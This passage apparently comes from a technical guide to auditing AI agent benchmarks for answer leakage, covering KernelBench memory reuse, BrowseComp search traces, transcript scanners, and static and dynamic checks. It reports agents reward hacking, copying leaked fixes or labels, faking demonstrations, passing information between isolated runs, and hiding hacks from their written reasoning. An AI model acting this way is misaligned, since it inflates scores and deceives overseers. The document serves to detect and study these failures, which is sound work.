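The simplest repair is to run the tested kernel before the reference, so that the answer does not yet exist when the kernel allocates memory. Repairs matter even more in training than in testing, because a model that gets a reward for an empty kernel will learn to write more empty kernels. *Kevin* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model on KernelBench tasks, describes how the model could exploit the harness by copying the reference program instead of writing a kernel. The researchers added strict rule-based checks to prevent this.

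Running the kernel first doesn't stop other kernels from affecting it. *KernelZero* (2026) found that programs sharing a GPU interfered with each other, which made the correctness checks and timings unreliable. Its harness runs one kernel at a time on each GPU, each in its own process, which ends when the evaluation does.

State can also persist within the evaluation of a single kernel. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a kernel that computed the correct output on a first pass, then did no work on the later passes, which the harness timed. The correct values were still there from the first pass. The benchmark now repeats the correctness check with new random inputs and clears the GPU's cache before each timed pass. New inputs help only if they change the answer. METR removed tasks whose outputs barely varied between random seeds, because a kernel could pass them by returning a stored result.

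KernelBench includes tasks with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of what they have seen. In some tasks the network kept this summary from one call to the next, so the correct output depended on what the harness had run before. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* now passes the summary in as an input and returns it as an output.

The same update describes a check that catches many empty kernels, regardless of how they pass. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 takes about 137 billion operations. An H100, a common GPU for AI work, can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision in question, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel with a shorter reported time can't have done the full multiplication. The check can miss a kernel that computes half of the result and reuses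 existing values for the rest, because its time may be plausible.

These repairs prevent leaks through memory, but they don't make the correctness check reliable in general. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted faults in working kernels and found that KernelBench's official check still missed 16.9% of the faults known to change the output.

### Search traces in BrowseComp

Anthropic found another way for information to pass between runs when it ran BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's report. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent page for each visitor's search, with the search terms in the page's address. Search engines can index these pages. An agent that searches such a site therefore publishes its query unintentionally, and an agent working on the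 same question weeks later may find it.

One agent worked out that "multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle" and noted that the pages contained no real information about the question. The post compares the process to stigmergy, a biologist's term for coordination through traces in a shared environment, as when ants follow and reinforce each other's scent trails.

Unlike the decrypted answer key and the other leaked answers, the traces may contain no answer, but they can show how earlier agents broke the question down and which guesses they tried. Suppose a question describes a scientist by a birthplace, a prize and a hobby. A later agent that sees a page address containing a name and the prize can infer that an earlier agent suspected that person. This saves the later agent a long search if the guess was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may waste time on it or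 trust it too much because several agents had made the same guess.

It is unclear whether this raises scores. A reader of the post asked how an agent would use the knowledge that another had searched before, and the post says Anthropic gave too little detail to show whether agents with access to the traces reached the same searches faster. The post also suggests that the traces may make an agent more confident that it is being tested, which could change its behaviour in other ways. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* does not measure the effect either. Its corrected scores deal with unintended solutions, and an agent that got only a useful hint from a trace might not count as having one.

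The post argues that the problem will grow, because each evaluation adds pages and few disappear. This seems likely for a benchmark that many developers run, since agents given the same question tend to make similar searches. Anthropic found that blocking individual addresses was not enough, which makes sense because the next search may create a new one. The post proposes searching such sites for a benchmark's questions before release, as a baseline, and again after each round of testing. It also suggests sending agents' searches through a system that can't write to the public web, which would protect later runs but leave existing pages in place.

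Agents can also pass information between runs deliberately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, had exchanged information through a shared service, although OpenAI meant their runs to be isolated.

### What linked runs do to the statistics

Side effects make a score less certain as well as biased, because linked runs tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose *n* runs fall into groups of *m*. Each run's result has variance σ², any two results in the same group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. The variance of a group's total is *m*σ² from the separate runs plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² from the links between them. Adding up the *n*/*m* groups and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average score:

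variance = (σ² / *n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the *n* runs were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/*n*. The effective number of runs, *n*ₑ, is therefore *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), the same formula as for tasks from one repository. With 100 runs in groups of 10 and ρ = 0.3, *n*ₑ is 100/3.7, or about 27.

For an agent that succeeds about half the time, the 95% margin of error is then about 19 points instead of 10. If two agents each complete 100 such runs and their scores differ by 15 points, an evaluator who assumes independence will calculate a margin of about 14 points for the difference and call it significant, although the real margin is about 27 points.

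Adding runs to the existing groups hardly helps. With ten groups and a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size *n*ₑ cannot exceed about 33, however large the groups become. The evaluator needs more groups, which means more separately reset environments. Evaluators can also easily misjudge what counts as a group. If all 100 runs write to one shared service and the correlation is still 0.3, they form a single group, and *n*ₑ is about 3.

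Runs can be linked without any leak. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Runs that share an overloaded machine may therefore all do worse. The formula also covers this case if the links within a group are equally strong. When each run mainly affects the next one, it is safer to treat each group's average as a single observation and calculate the margin from the spread of those averages.

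Side effects can most distort repeated runs of the same task. Claude, for example, could find working solutions from earlier runs when it read the git history of previous trials. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task on its own, but always passes if it finds such a solution. The table shows the effect over five runs.

| Measure | Independent runs | Each run can read the earlier ones |
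|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 40% | 72% |
| Chance that all five pass | 1% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one passes | 92% | 92% |

The leak distorts the second measure most, because a success in the first run makes the other four succeed too. Anthropic recommends this measure for customer-facing agents, whose users expect a good result every time, so the leak could make an unreliable agent look dependable. The third measure doesn't change, because the first success never depends on an earlier one.

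### Listing what runs share

The static check begins with a list of everything that one run can write to and that another run, or the scorer, can read. Common entries are:

| Shared resource | What a run may leave there | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Website or database | Orders, messages, changed records | Restore a saved copy before every run |
| Package cache | Later releases that contain the fix | Give each run its own copy |
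| The agent's memory | Notes and solutions from other tasks | Empty it, unless the claim includes it |
| GPU memory | Results of the reference or another kernel | Run the kernel first, in its own process |
| Outside websites | Pages created by searches | Block or redirect the searches, since it can't delete the pages |

The auditor then reads the code that resets each resource and checks when it runs. If the harness cleans up at the end of a run, a crash may skip the cleanup, so it is safer to reset before every start. The reset should also cover everything on the list, including files outside the project's folder, and a failed reset should stop the evaluation. If several runs happen at once, resetting between them isn't enough, because they can affect each other while they are running.

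Reading the harness code takes little effort and can find a leak before any agent has used it. A careful reader of KernelBench's code could have seen that the reference ran first and shared its memory with the kernel. But the reader would also have had to know that PyTorch's `torch.empty` doesn't clear the memory it reserves, which the harness code doesn't show. Tools can catch some of the leaks that a reader would miss. *Racer*, for example, analyses kernels symbolically and can warn when a kernel reads memory before anything has been written to it.

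Outside services are the main gap in a static review, because the auditor can't read a shop's code and the shop can change it without notice. The harness also doesn't show that a search writes something, since the search looks like a read request to both the agent and the auditor. An auditor who tried to list every writable resource before the BrowseComp runs would probably have left out the search pages of commercial websites. The best a static review can do is treat every outside service as writable until a test suggests otherwise.

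### Testing for links between runs

An *isolation test* runs each task alone in a fresh environment and again as part of a normal batch. If the agent does better in the batch, something may be passing between runs. Both versions need the same computing resources, or the comparison will partly measure how busy the machines were. A batch may also leak answers and slow the agent down at the same time, so the two effects can cancel out.

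An *order test* shuffles the tasks and compares results by position. In the example of the five linked runs, the success rate rises from 40% in the first run to 92% in the fifth, which would happen only by chance if the runs were independent. Reversing the order of the reference and the kernel applies the same test on a small scale. A kernel that passes only when it runs second depends on something the reference left behind. Shuffling won't reveal a trace that all the runs can access equally, such as a web page from last month's evaluation.

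The auditor can also compare the environment before and after a run by listing the files, exporting the database and checking for programs that are still running. This finds changes even if no later agent has exploited them. Most changes, such as new timestamps and log entries, will be harmless, so someone has to decide which could help an agent in another run. The comparison misses anything the auditor didn't record, which often includes GPU memory and always includes the records of outside companies.

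A more specific check is the *marker test*, in which the auditor plants a random string in one run, for example in a file, a customer's address or the agent's notes, and searches for it from another. Finding it proves that information can pass between the runs. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) uses a similar idea in some of its 149 tests of GPU programs, where disclosure of a planted value confirms that a memory error occurred.

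For leftover GPU memory, a good marker is "not a number", a special value that fails any ordinary comparison. If the harness fills the free memory with it before the kernel runs, any output the kernel fails to write will be visibly wrong. Filling the memory with zeros also removes the reference's answer, but it is less effective because zero may be the right value. For example, half of the product of two triangular matrices consists of zeros, so a kernel that never wrote that half would still pass.

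Markers are harder to use on the public web. A site may take days or weeks to publish a page, and a search engine may take longer to index it, so finding nothing the next day is weak evidence. The test also leaves more of the kind of material the auditor is looking for. The auditor should use a phrase unrelated to the benchmark, so that at least it can't help a later agent.

In any of these tests, a single clean run is weak evidence that there is no leak. The first run in a new environment has no earlier run to inherit from, so the auditor needs at least two runs to see a link. Even then, the leak may appear only occasionally, because PyTorch doesn't always reuse the same block of memory and an agent doesn't always look in the cache. If a leak appears in 5% of runs, the auditor needs 59 independent runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A marker reduces that number considerably,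 because the auditor can look for it directly instead of waiting for an agent to find something useful.

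## Reading transcripts for signs of leakage

An auditor who reads the transcript of a run can often see the agent using a leak. If the agent opens an answer file or prints the commit that contains the fix, the transcript includes both the command and its output. But a long evaluation can produce up to a billion tokens (word fragments) for a single task, far more than people can read. Auditors therefore leave most of the reading to language models, as Jain did for SWE-bench Pro.

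### How a scanner works

A *transcript scanner* searches transcripts for signs of a particular fault. The simplest kind looks for fixed text, such as a forbidden web address. It misses anything its author didn't think of, and it can't determine whether the agent was supposed to open a given file. A model-based scanner gives a language model the transcript and written criteria for judging it.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, by Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, describes how to build such scanners and measure their errors. The researchers built four, which look for access to the answer, guessable tasks, unclear answer formats and broken tools. The first two faults can inflate a score, and the other two mostly lower it.

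They developed the scanner for access to the answer as follows:

1. They wrote a rubric with a severity scale from 0 to 3.
2. Human reviewers used the rubric to label a development set of transcripts, without seeing any scanner results.
3. The researchers wrote a prompt that gives the model the criteria, the transcript and, where available, the expected answer. The model returns a score and cites the messages that support it. They revised the prompt by studying cases where the scanner and the reviewers disagreed.
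4. They froze the prompt and ran the scanner on a held-out test set. It contained new tasks from two benchmarks used in development, as well as three benchmarks that the scanner had not met before.
5. Reviewers checked a sample of the results, including transcripts that the scanner had passed as clean.

The held-out test matters because a prompt that someone has revised to fit one set of labels will look more accurate on that set than on others. The severity scale separates reaching an answer from benefiting from it:

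| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent shows no sign of being able to reach the answer, or its attempts fail |
| 1 | The agent can reach something unintended, but it may not be useful |
| 2 | The agent can reach forbidden material, such as the solution code, but this isn't enough to pass |
| 3 | The agent reaches the answer and passes as a result |

A score of 2 or 3 counts as a flag. Even a 3 doesn't measure how much leakage inflated the evaluation result, because the agent might have passed without the leaked answer.

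### Error rates

The scanner read 1,081 test transcripts, and people checked 333 of them. *Sensitivity* (the share of real violations it flags) and *specificity* (the share of clean transcripts it does not flag) summarise its errors. Mohl and colleagues ran the same prompt on two models and also tried combining the models' scores.

| Rule for raising a flag | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that were right |
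|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 gives 2 or more | 0.70 | 0.84 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives 2 or more | 0.42 | 0.95 | 62% |
| Either model gives 2 or more | 0.75 | 0.80 | 37% |
| The two scores average 2 or more | 0.39 | 0.96 | 64% |

GPT-5.4 found more of the violations than Sonnet did but raised more false alarms. Counting a flag from either model increased sensitivity only slightly, since Sonnet caught few violations that GPT-5.4 had missed.

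GPT-5.4 flagged 52 of the 62 violations that reviewers confirmed, or 84%, but this figure overstates the scanner's sensitivity. Because violations were rare, the researchers deliberately checked a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so each missed violation in the sample represents several others that nobody checked. Weighting the sample to correct for this lowers the estimate to 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 84%.

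The human labels are imperfect too. Reviewers of the test set could see the scanner's output, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. They may also have missed violations that the scanner missed, particularly in long transcripts full of code. Both problems would make the scanner look better than it is. But the researchers didn't try to maximize either model's performance, so a scanner tuned to one benchmark could do better.

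### Plot labels and false alarms

The clearest case the scanner found was in CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research by running its code. In one task, the agent had to run three scripts in order and report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the final plot. GPT-5.4, acting as the agent, opened the plotting script, found both labels in the code, and reported them without running any of the scripts. The scanner and the human reviewer both gave this a 3.

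Many CORE-Bench tasks had the same fault. In the benchmark's easy version, which supplies all the code, reviewers marked every transcript as at least a potential violation. Some answers were also easy to guess. Agents reported p-values as "<0.05" because scientific papers often do, and one agent that couldn't read a plot chose between the only two countries in the dataset. The scanner for guessable tasks had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.86 when GPT-5.4 ran it, though people checked only 79 of its results.

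The scanners had the opposite problem with CVE-Bench, wrongly marking almost all of its transcripts as potentially problematic. Agents in this benchmark have to break into software, so looking for information they aren't supposed to have is part of the task. A scanner given only general criteria can't distinguish the secrets an agent is supposed to steal from the answers it isn't supposed to use.

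One CVE-Bench transcript was harder to judge. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, needed a secret key for a program called D-Tale and used the right one, "Dtale", without looking for it, apparently because it remembered the key from its training data. Both scanner models and the human reviewer gave this a 1. The key is public, so a human attacker could look it up. Whether using it is a leak depends on whether people take the score to describe attacks on well-known software or on software the model has never seen.

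τ²-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, confused only one of the scanner models. GPT-5.4 treated an order number that came up in ordinary conversation as leaked information and gave the transcript a 3. Sonnet and the human reviewer gave it a 0. The development set had contained no conversations of this kind.

### How far to trust a flag

A flag is less reliable when violations are rarer. Suppose an evaluation has 2,000 runs and the agent had improper access to the answer in 5% of them. A scanner with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84 would produce these results:

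- Of the 100 runs with a violation, it flags 70 and misses 30.
- Of the 1,900 clean runs, it wrongly flags 16%, or 304.
- Of its 374 flags, 70 are right, or about 19%.

In general, if *p* is the share of runs with a violation, the share of flags that are right is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

In the test set, 39% of flags were right, because violations were more common there. The published error rates imply that roughly 15% of the test transcripts contained violations. Jain's auditor attributed 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro to retrieval. If violations were that common, about 88% of flags would be right. If only 0.2% of transcripts contained violations, fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

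An auditor who treated every flag as a violation would therefore report 374 affected runs instead of 100. But the flags are useful for deciding what to read. A careful reviewer who read only the 374 flagged transcripts would find 70 violations, compared with about 19 in the same number of transcripts chosen at random.

At the same 5% rate, Sonnet would be right in 31% of its flags because of its higher specificity, but it would miss 58 of the 100 violations. GPT-5.4 is the better choice if people will check every flag. Sonnet may be better if reviewers have little time and only need to establish that a leak exists.

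The right value of *p* may also be changing. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that is true, a larger share of flags will be false unless scanners also improve. The change would have less effect on leaks that require no cheating, such as a bug report that contains the fix.

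The calculation also assumes that specificity is the same across benchmarks, but the false alarms on CVE-Bench show that it isn't. The 0.84 figure averages benchmarks where the scanner raised few false alarms with others where it raised many. An auditor should check a random sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts from the benchmark being audited before relying on published error rates.

### How many transcripts to read

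When a scanner finds no violations, the auditor needs to know how much that proves. Suppose a share *r* of runs contain a violation, and the scanner detects a share *s* of those. A randomly chosen transcript then reveals a violation with probability *rs*, and *n* independent transcripts all fail to reveal one with probability

(1 − *rs*)ⁿ

To rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05 when *r* is 0.05:

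(1 − 0.05*s*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.05*s*)

The formula gives 74 transcripts at a sensitivity of 80%, which Mohl and colleagues assume for human readers, and 119 at 50%, their cautious assumption for a scanner. They round these to about 75 and 120. A reader who never missed a violation would need 59. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, *n* is approximately 3/(*rs*).

The paper says that a scanner with 50% sensitivity needs more than 199 transcripts for a limit of 2.5%. That is too few, since the formula gives 239. The paper's figure matches a limit of 3%.

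The method assumes a person checks every flag and dismisses the false ones. With a specificity of 0.84, a scanner would wrongly flag about 19 of 120 clean transcripts, so "no violations found" means someone has read those 19 and dismissed every flag. The transcripts must also be independent. Ten runs of one task usually expose the agent to the same files, so they provide much less evidence than single runs of ten different tasks.

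Whether a 5% limit is strict enough depends on how the score will be used. If an agent benefited from the answer in fewer than 5% of runs, access to the answer raised its score by at most 5 points. An error of that size may be acceptable in a rough estimate of ability, but it could reverse the order of two agents 3 points apart. Ruling out a rate of 1% with a sensitivity of 0.70 requires reading 427 transcripts.

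Measuring how often violations occur, or how well a scanner detects them, takes more work than ruling out a high rate. To estimate the violation rate, Mohl and colleagues recommend reading about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of error below 5 percentage points if the true rate is under 10%. To measure a scanner's sensitivity, they recommend about 100 confirmed violations, which would require reading around 1,000 transcripts at a 10% violation rate. Their own test set had only 62 confirmed violations.

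### Comparing transcripts with one another

A scanner that reads one transcript at a time can miss a pattern that is obvious across many. An agent that guesses one unusual answer correctly may be lucky, but if agents on several tasks all open the same file just before answering, that file is worth checking.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a tool that searches whole collections of transcripts. Meerkat groups similar transcripts into clusters and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It then gives an AI agent the collection, the clusters and a plain-language description of the violation. The agent can skip clusters that look harmless, compare suspicious transcripts with similar ones, and return to a cluster to look more closely. The agent scores each transcript and identifies any group of transcripts that together reveal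 a violation.

The researchers used Meerkat to examine 364 transcripts from the submission that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026 with a score of 81.8%. Its scaffold gave the agent files called `AGENTS.md`, which on two tasks clearly contained the exact answers the scorer expected. According to one file, an earlier run had failed because it wrote the wrong name to `result.txt`. The file also contained the right name. The agent copied that name and, as verification, checked that its answer matched the file.

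Stein and colleagues call this developer cheating. Judging by its wording, the note seems to come from the results of an earlier run, but it's unclear whether a person or a program wrote it. Either way, the score is inflated. To estimate by how much, they replaced the result of every task whose transcript mentioned an `AGENTS.md` file with the result from the next-best submission that used the same model. This lowered the score to 71.7%, which would have put the submission in 14th place. The 10-point drop is a rough estimate because some of the replaced tasks may have had a file that didn't contain an answer, and the two submissions used different scaffolds.

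Meerkat also found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges. That is 3.4%, about four times the rate that earlier audits reported. In BountyBench, another security benchmark, an agent lacked the software it needed and built a fake demonstration that passed the scorer without attacking the real program.

Meerkat had a consistent but modest advantage in detecting reward hacking in controlled tests, where each collection held 10 to 100 transcripts with few or no hacks. Scanners that read transcripts one by one were already fairly good at this. An agent that searched the same collections without clusters often failed, especially in the larger ones, so the clustering seems to matter, but it is also a weak point. In a separate test on requests for help with cyberattacks, the researchers added text that scattered related transcripts across clusters, and Meerkat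 did little better than chance. A developer who wanted to hide cheating might be able to do something similar.

### Detectors in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers know which transcripts contain a hack, so they don't have to rely on reviewers to find them all. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a test built from 517 coding conversations, 249 of which contain no hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations under instructions to make the hacks subtle and realistic. Three software engineers then reviewed them, and the researchers dropped any the engineers rejected.

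The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These figures are easy to misread, and the paper itself describes the second as the share of hacks detected. They are actually macro F1 scores. An F1 score combines two measures, *precision* (the share of flags that are right) and *recall* (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

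Macro F1 calculates the F1 score once for hacks and once for clean conversations, then averages the two. On a set divided almost evenly, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A detector that flags too few conversations can score lower. One that never raised a false alarm but found only one hack in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 had this problem when it judged single conversations. All its flags were right, but it missed most of the hacks.

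Comparing conversations helped every model. It worked better when more of the conversations in a group were clean, which suits most evaluations because violations are usually in the minority. Increasing the group from one conversation to five helped much more than increasing it from five to ten.

Some of the detectors' mistakes can inform scanner prompts. Detectors often failed to flag a hack because the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its actions. Neither is relevant to whether leakage affected the score. The detectors also dismissed some hacks as just poor engineering, even after the researchers gave them more specific instructions.

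The type of hack also made a large difference. When models detected a problem, they usually identified it correctly if the agent had changed the tests or written code to fit particular test cases. They were much worse at identifying leaked information and misuse of tools, where the same action can be legitimate in one task and forbidden in another. To identify leaked information, a scanner needs information about what the agent was allowed to see. An auditor can help by including both the claim conditions and the reference solution in the prompt.

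Deshpande and colleagues tested the leading models of January 2026, and newer ones may do better. Their conversations were also synthetic, and a model that invents a hack for a story may leave different clues from one that hacks a real scorer.

### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act. A scanner can easily detect a shortcut if the model openly describes it there, such as by planning to read the labels from the code instead of running it, but the model may not mention the shortcut.

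Some kinds of training make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

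Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model admitted would then have fallen from about 89 to 80. An auditor who counted admissions would have concluded that hacking had become less common.

In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the change. The affected run was small and did not produce a model that Google released, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But an auditor usually can't find out how a developer trained a model's reasoning, and so can't assume that a model didn't hack just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

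A scanner should check what the agent did and what it submitted. In one SWE-bench Verified run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found in the git history the official fix for a bug in Django, a web framework. It then submitted the same change, including the explanatory comment. The git command and the matching comment would have exposed the copying even if the agent had written nothing about it.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) proposes measuring how much reasoning a model needs as another way to catch shortcuts it doesn't mention. A model that exploits a loophole should need less reasoning than one that works the problem out. This worked on mathematics and coding tasks with planted loopholes, where a monitor that only reads the text would struggle. The method may mistake answers to easy or memorised problems for hacks, since those also take little reasoning.

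An agent can also have the answer without showing it in the transcript. Mohl and colleagues gave agents the reference solution in their instructions to create more examples for development. They told most of the agents not to reveal it, and removed those instructions from the transcripts before scanning. The transcripts rarely showed clearly that the agent had the answer. Agents often did the work themselves, and sometimes failed with a solution of their own. The leak did not raise the score in those runs, so a scanner that found nothing was correct about the result, even though it missed that the environment had leaked the answer.

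### What each class of leakage leaves behind

Transcripts reveal some of the five classes of leakage much better than others.

| Class | What a transcript may show | What it usually misses | How well it reveals the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged state | The agent opens a file, commit or web page that contains the answer | Hints hidden in ordinary observations, and searches that the harness doesn't log | Well, if the agent has to fetch the information |
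| Reward channels | The agent edits tests, addresses the judge or submits repeated guesses | Weak tests that pass an honest but incomplete solution | Well for tampering, badly for weak tests |
| Side effects | The agent reads notes or code from an earlier run | Leftover memory, and which run left a file behind | Unevenly |
| Overlap between development and test | The agent uses a fact it never looked up, or reproduces the official fix | Anything it remembers and presents as its own work | Badly |
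| Test tasks that misrepresent the claim | Almost nothing | How the benchmark's makers chose the tasks | Very badly |

A transcript records only what passes through the channels that the harness logs. In KernelBench, the harness left the reference result in GPU memory. The transcript of such a run shows an agent writing a faulty kernel and a scorer accepting it, but not where the correct numbers came from. A scanner could detect that the kernel never writes its output, but only if it can analyze GPU code. Reading more transcripts does not help when a channel leaves no trace, because the sensitivity *s* for that channel is zero and the sample size formula has no solution.

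The transcript of a reinforcement-learning policy contains no reasoning to read. A field such as `target_id` would be visible in the recorded observations, but a height that is 2 mm too large would look like noise.

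## Choosing between static and dynamic checks

A *static check* reads the evaluation's code, data and configuration without running anything. A *dynamic check* runs an agent or the harness, or reads transcripts. A static check can find a channel that no agent has ever used. Reading transcripts reveals only the channels that agents used in the recorded runs, but it confirms that they used them.

Static and dynamic checks can give very different impressions of the same evaluation. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) audited nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. For each setup, they asked whether the model could have trained on published solutions, whether the agent could have retrieved them during a run, and whether the evaluation code itself could have exposed answers. Of these 27 possible channels, they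 judged 11 open, 13 partly open, 3 unknown and none closed. But they confirmed a leak in only four setups, each time through the evaluation code.

Part of this contrast comes from their rule, which counted a channel as closed only if they had complete evidence that it was, and treated missing evidence as unknown. The rule is sensible because a missing log doesn't show that nothing happened, but "none closed" is a much weaker finding than "all leaking". They also ran 40 web queries for 20 SWE-bench tasks. Seven led directly to the reference solution and 23 to part of it. These results show what an agent could find by searching, but not whether any agent searched.

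Evidence from runs, by contrast, covers only the scaffolds that were run. The leaderboard's records show that agents using one scaffold visited copies of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, 29 times. Yang and colleagues were auditing a different scaffold on the same benchmark, so they left open whether its agents had done the same.

### Auditing a score or a benchmark

Suppose every container in a benchmark holds a readable copy of the fix. An older agent uses it in 0.5% of runs and a newer one in 10%. The auditor has 200 transcripts from each agent and a scanner that detects 70% of such cases. For the older agent, the chance of finding nothing is

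(1 − 0.005 × 0.7)²⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

For the newer agent, it is less than one in a million.

An auditor who finds nothing in the older agent's runs can fairly conclude that its score is not much inflated, since the copy raised it by about half a point at most. The auditor can't conclude that the benchmark is sound, because the next agent may get a tenth of its results from the same file. Auditors should therefore give most weight to the runs when checking whether a published score is inflated, and to the files when checking whether a benchmark is fit for future agents.

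A clean result from a dynamic check stops being reliable when a stronger agent arrives, as happened with the git-history leak in SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, also object that monitoring runs can reveal a hack only after it has happened. A clean result from a static check holds as long as the files stay the same, but it doesn't cover the web, where someone may publish the answers at any time.

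### How each kind of check goes wrong

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured both kinds of error on the same code, although it looked for broken tools, not leaks. It checked whether the simulated tools in agent benchmarks work as described. The static half of its checker scans the code for suspicious patterns, such as a disabled safety check. The dynamic half calls each tool with trial inputs and compares the environment before and after.

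The static checks raised 23 warnings about 49 tools. Fourteen were correct, and they covered 14 of the 17 places where the researchers had confirmed a fault. This result probably overstates how well the static checks work, because the researchers had modelled several of the patterns on faults they already knew about. The dynamic checks found one fault that the static checks had missed. A tool for cancelling calendar events was supposed to remove them from the calendar, but the tools that list events still returned them.

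The researchers then planted 51 faults in real tools. The dynamic half detected 11 and missed 33, and the other 7 produced no usable result. In 29 of the 33 misses, one of the checker's rules covered the fault, but no trial input exposed it. Some of these faults may have had no effect, but the result still shows how much a dynamic check depends on the inputs it tries. In a search for leaks, the agents serve as the trial inputs, so an agent that never looks for an answer file won't expose one.

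Simple text searches tend to flag leaks that aren't there. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, searches each task's files and logs for signs of leaked answers. The search is deliberately oversensitive. It produced 348 hits on seven tasks, and a person who read them found no real leaks. Many agents, for example, had written "ground truth" about test cases they had invented themselves. At two minutes per hit, reading them all would take nearly 12 hours.

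It is also hard to tell from a list of permissions which ones matter. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors could identify permissions that an agent didn't need, using only its configuration. Flagging every permission gave an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.65 for a rule-based scanner and 0.70 for a language model. The paper also reports a leak in its own test. In one of the six data sources, the permission the task needed always came first, so a rule that looked only at the order got a perfect score. Leaks can therefore inflate the published detection rates of auditing tools as well as agents' scores.

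### Auto Benchmark Audit

The largest direct comparison of static and dynamic checks uses Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool presented in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent audits one task at a time. In static mode, it reads the instructions, the reference answer and the scoring code. In trajectory mode, it also reads the transcript and test results from an agent's attempt at the task. The auditing agent classifies each problem as minor if an expert could work around it and major otherwise.

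A static audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks found major issues in 25.7% of them. On eight benchmarks audited in both static and dynamic modes, the share of tasks with a major issue was 8.5 percentage points higher with transcripts, while the share with only minor issues was 2.4 points lower.

The modes disagreed more than you would expect from these averages. On average, static mode flagged 53% of the major issues that the auditor found with transcripts. The figure ranged from 29% to 63% across benchmarks, excluding one with very few tasks. Some of the disagreement may be random, since a language model can reach different verdicts on two readings of the same task. But part of it followed a pattern. The auditor detected contamination that occurred during a run only when it had transcripts, and it noticed leaks in the test suite mainly in static mode.

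The second result is surprising, because in trajectory mode the auditor had the test files as well. In that mode the auditor is instructed to check whether an agent's failures or passes reveal a problem with the task, which may have led it to overlook faults that didn't affect the run. If so, more evidence doesn't guarantee a more complete audit, and it is safer to do the two readings separately.

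Human reviewers judged 73% of a sample of 56 major static findings to be correct, and 92% of 25 major findings from trajectory mode. The comparison is rough, because the static sample covered 12 benchmarks and the trajectory sample covered only SWE-bench Verified. A static audit cost about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Trajectory mode also needs transcripts, which cost far more to produce if nobody has already run the agents.

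### BenchGuard

Tu and colleagues made a similar comparison with BenchGuard. They first gave language models only the files that define each task, then added a program that an agent had written for the task, along with its test results. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 exactly identified 83.3% of known defects with the task files alone and 91.7% with the program and test results added.

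There were only 12 known defects, so this improvement means finding one more defect. BenchGuard itself had found those 12 before the benchmark's makers confirmed them, so the percentages don't show how many defects it misses altogether. BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is a more independent test because experts had already identified 24 issues in 50 of its tasks. The table shows how many defects each model identified exactly.

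| Model | ScienceAgentBench, files only (of 12) | With agent programs | BIXBench, files only (of 24) | With summaries of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
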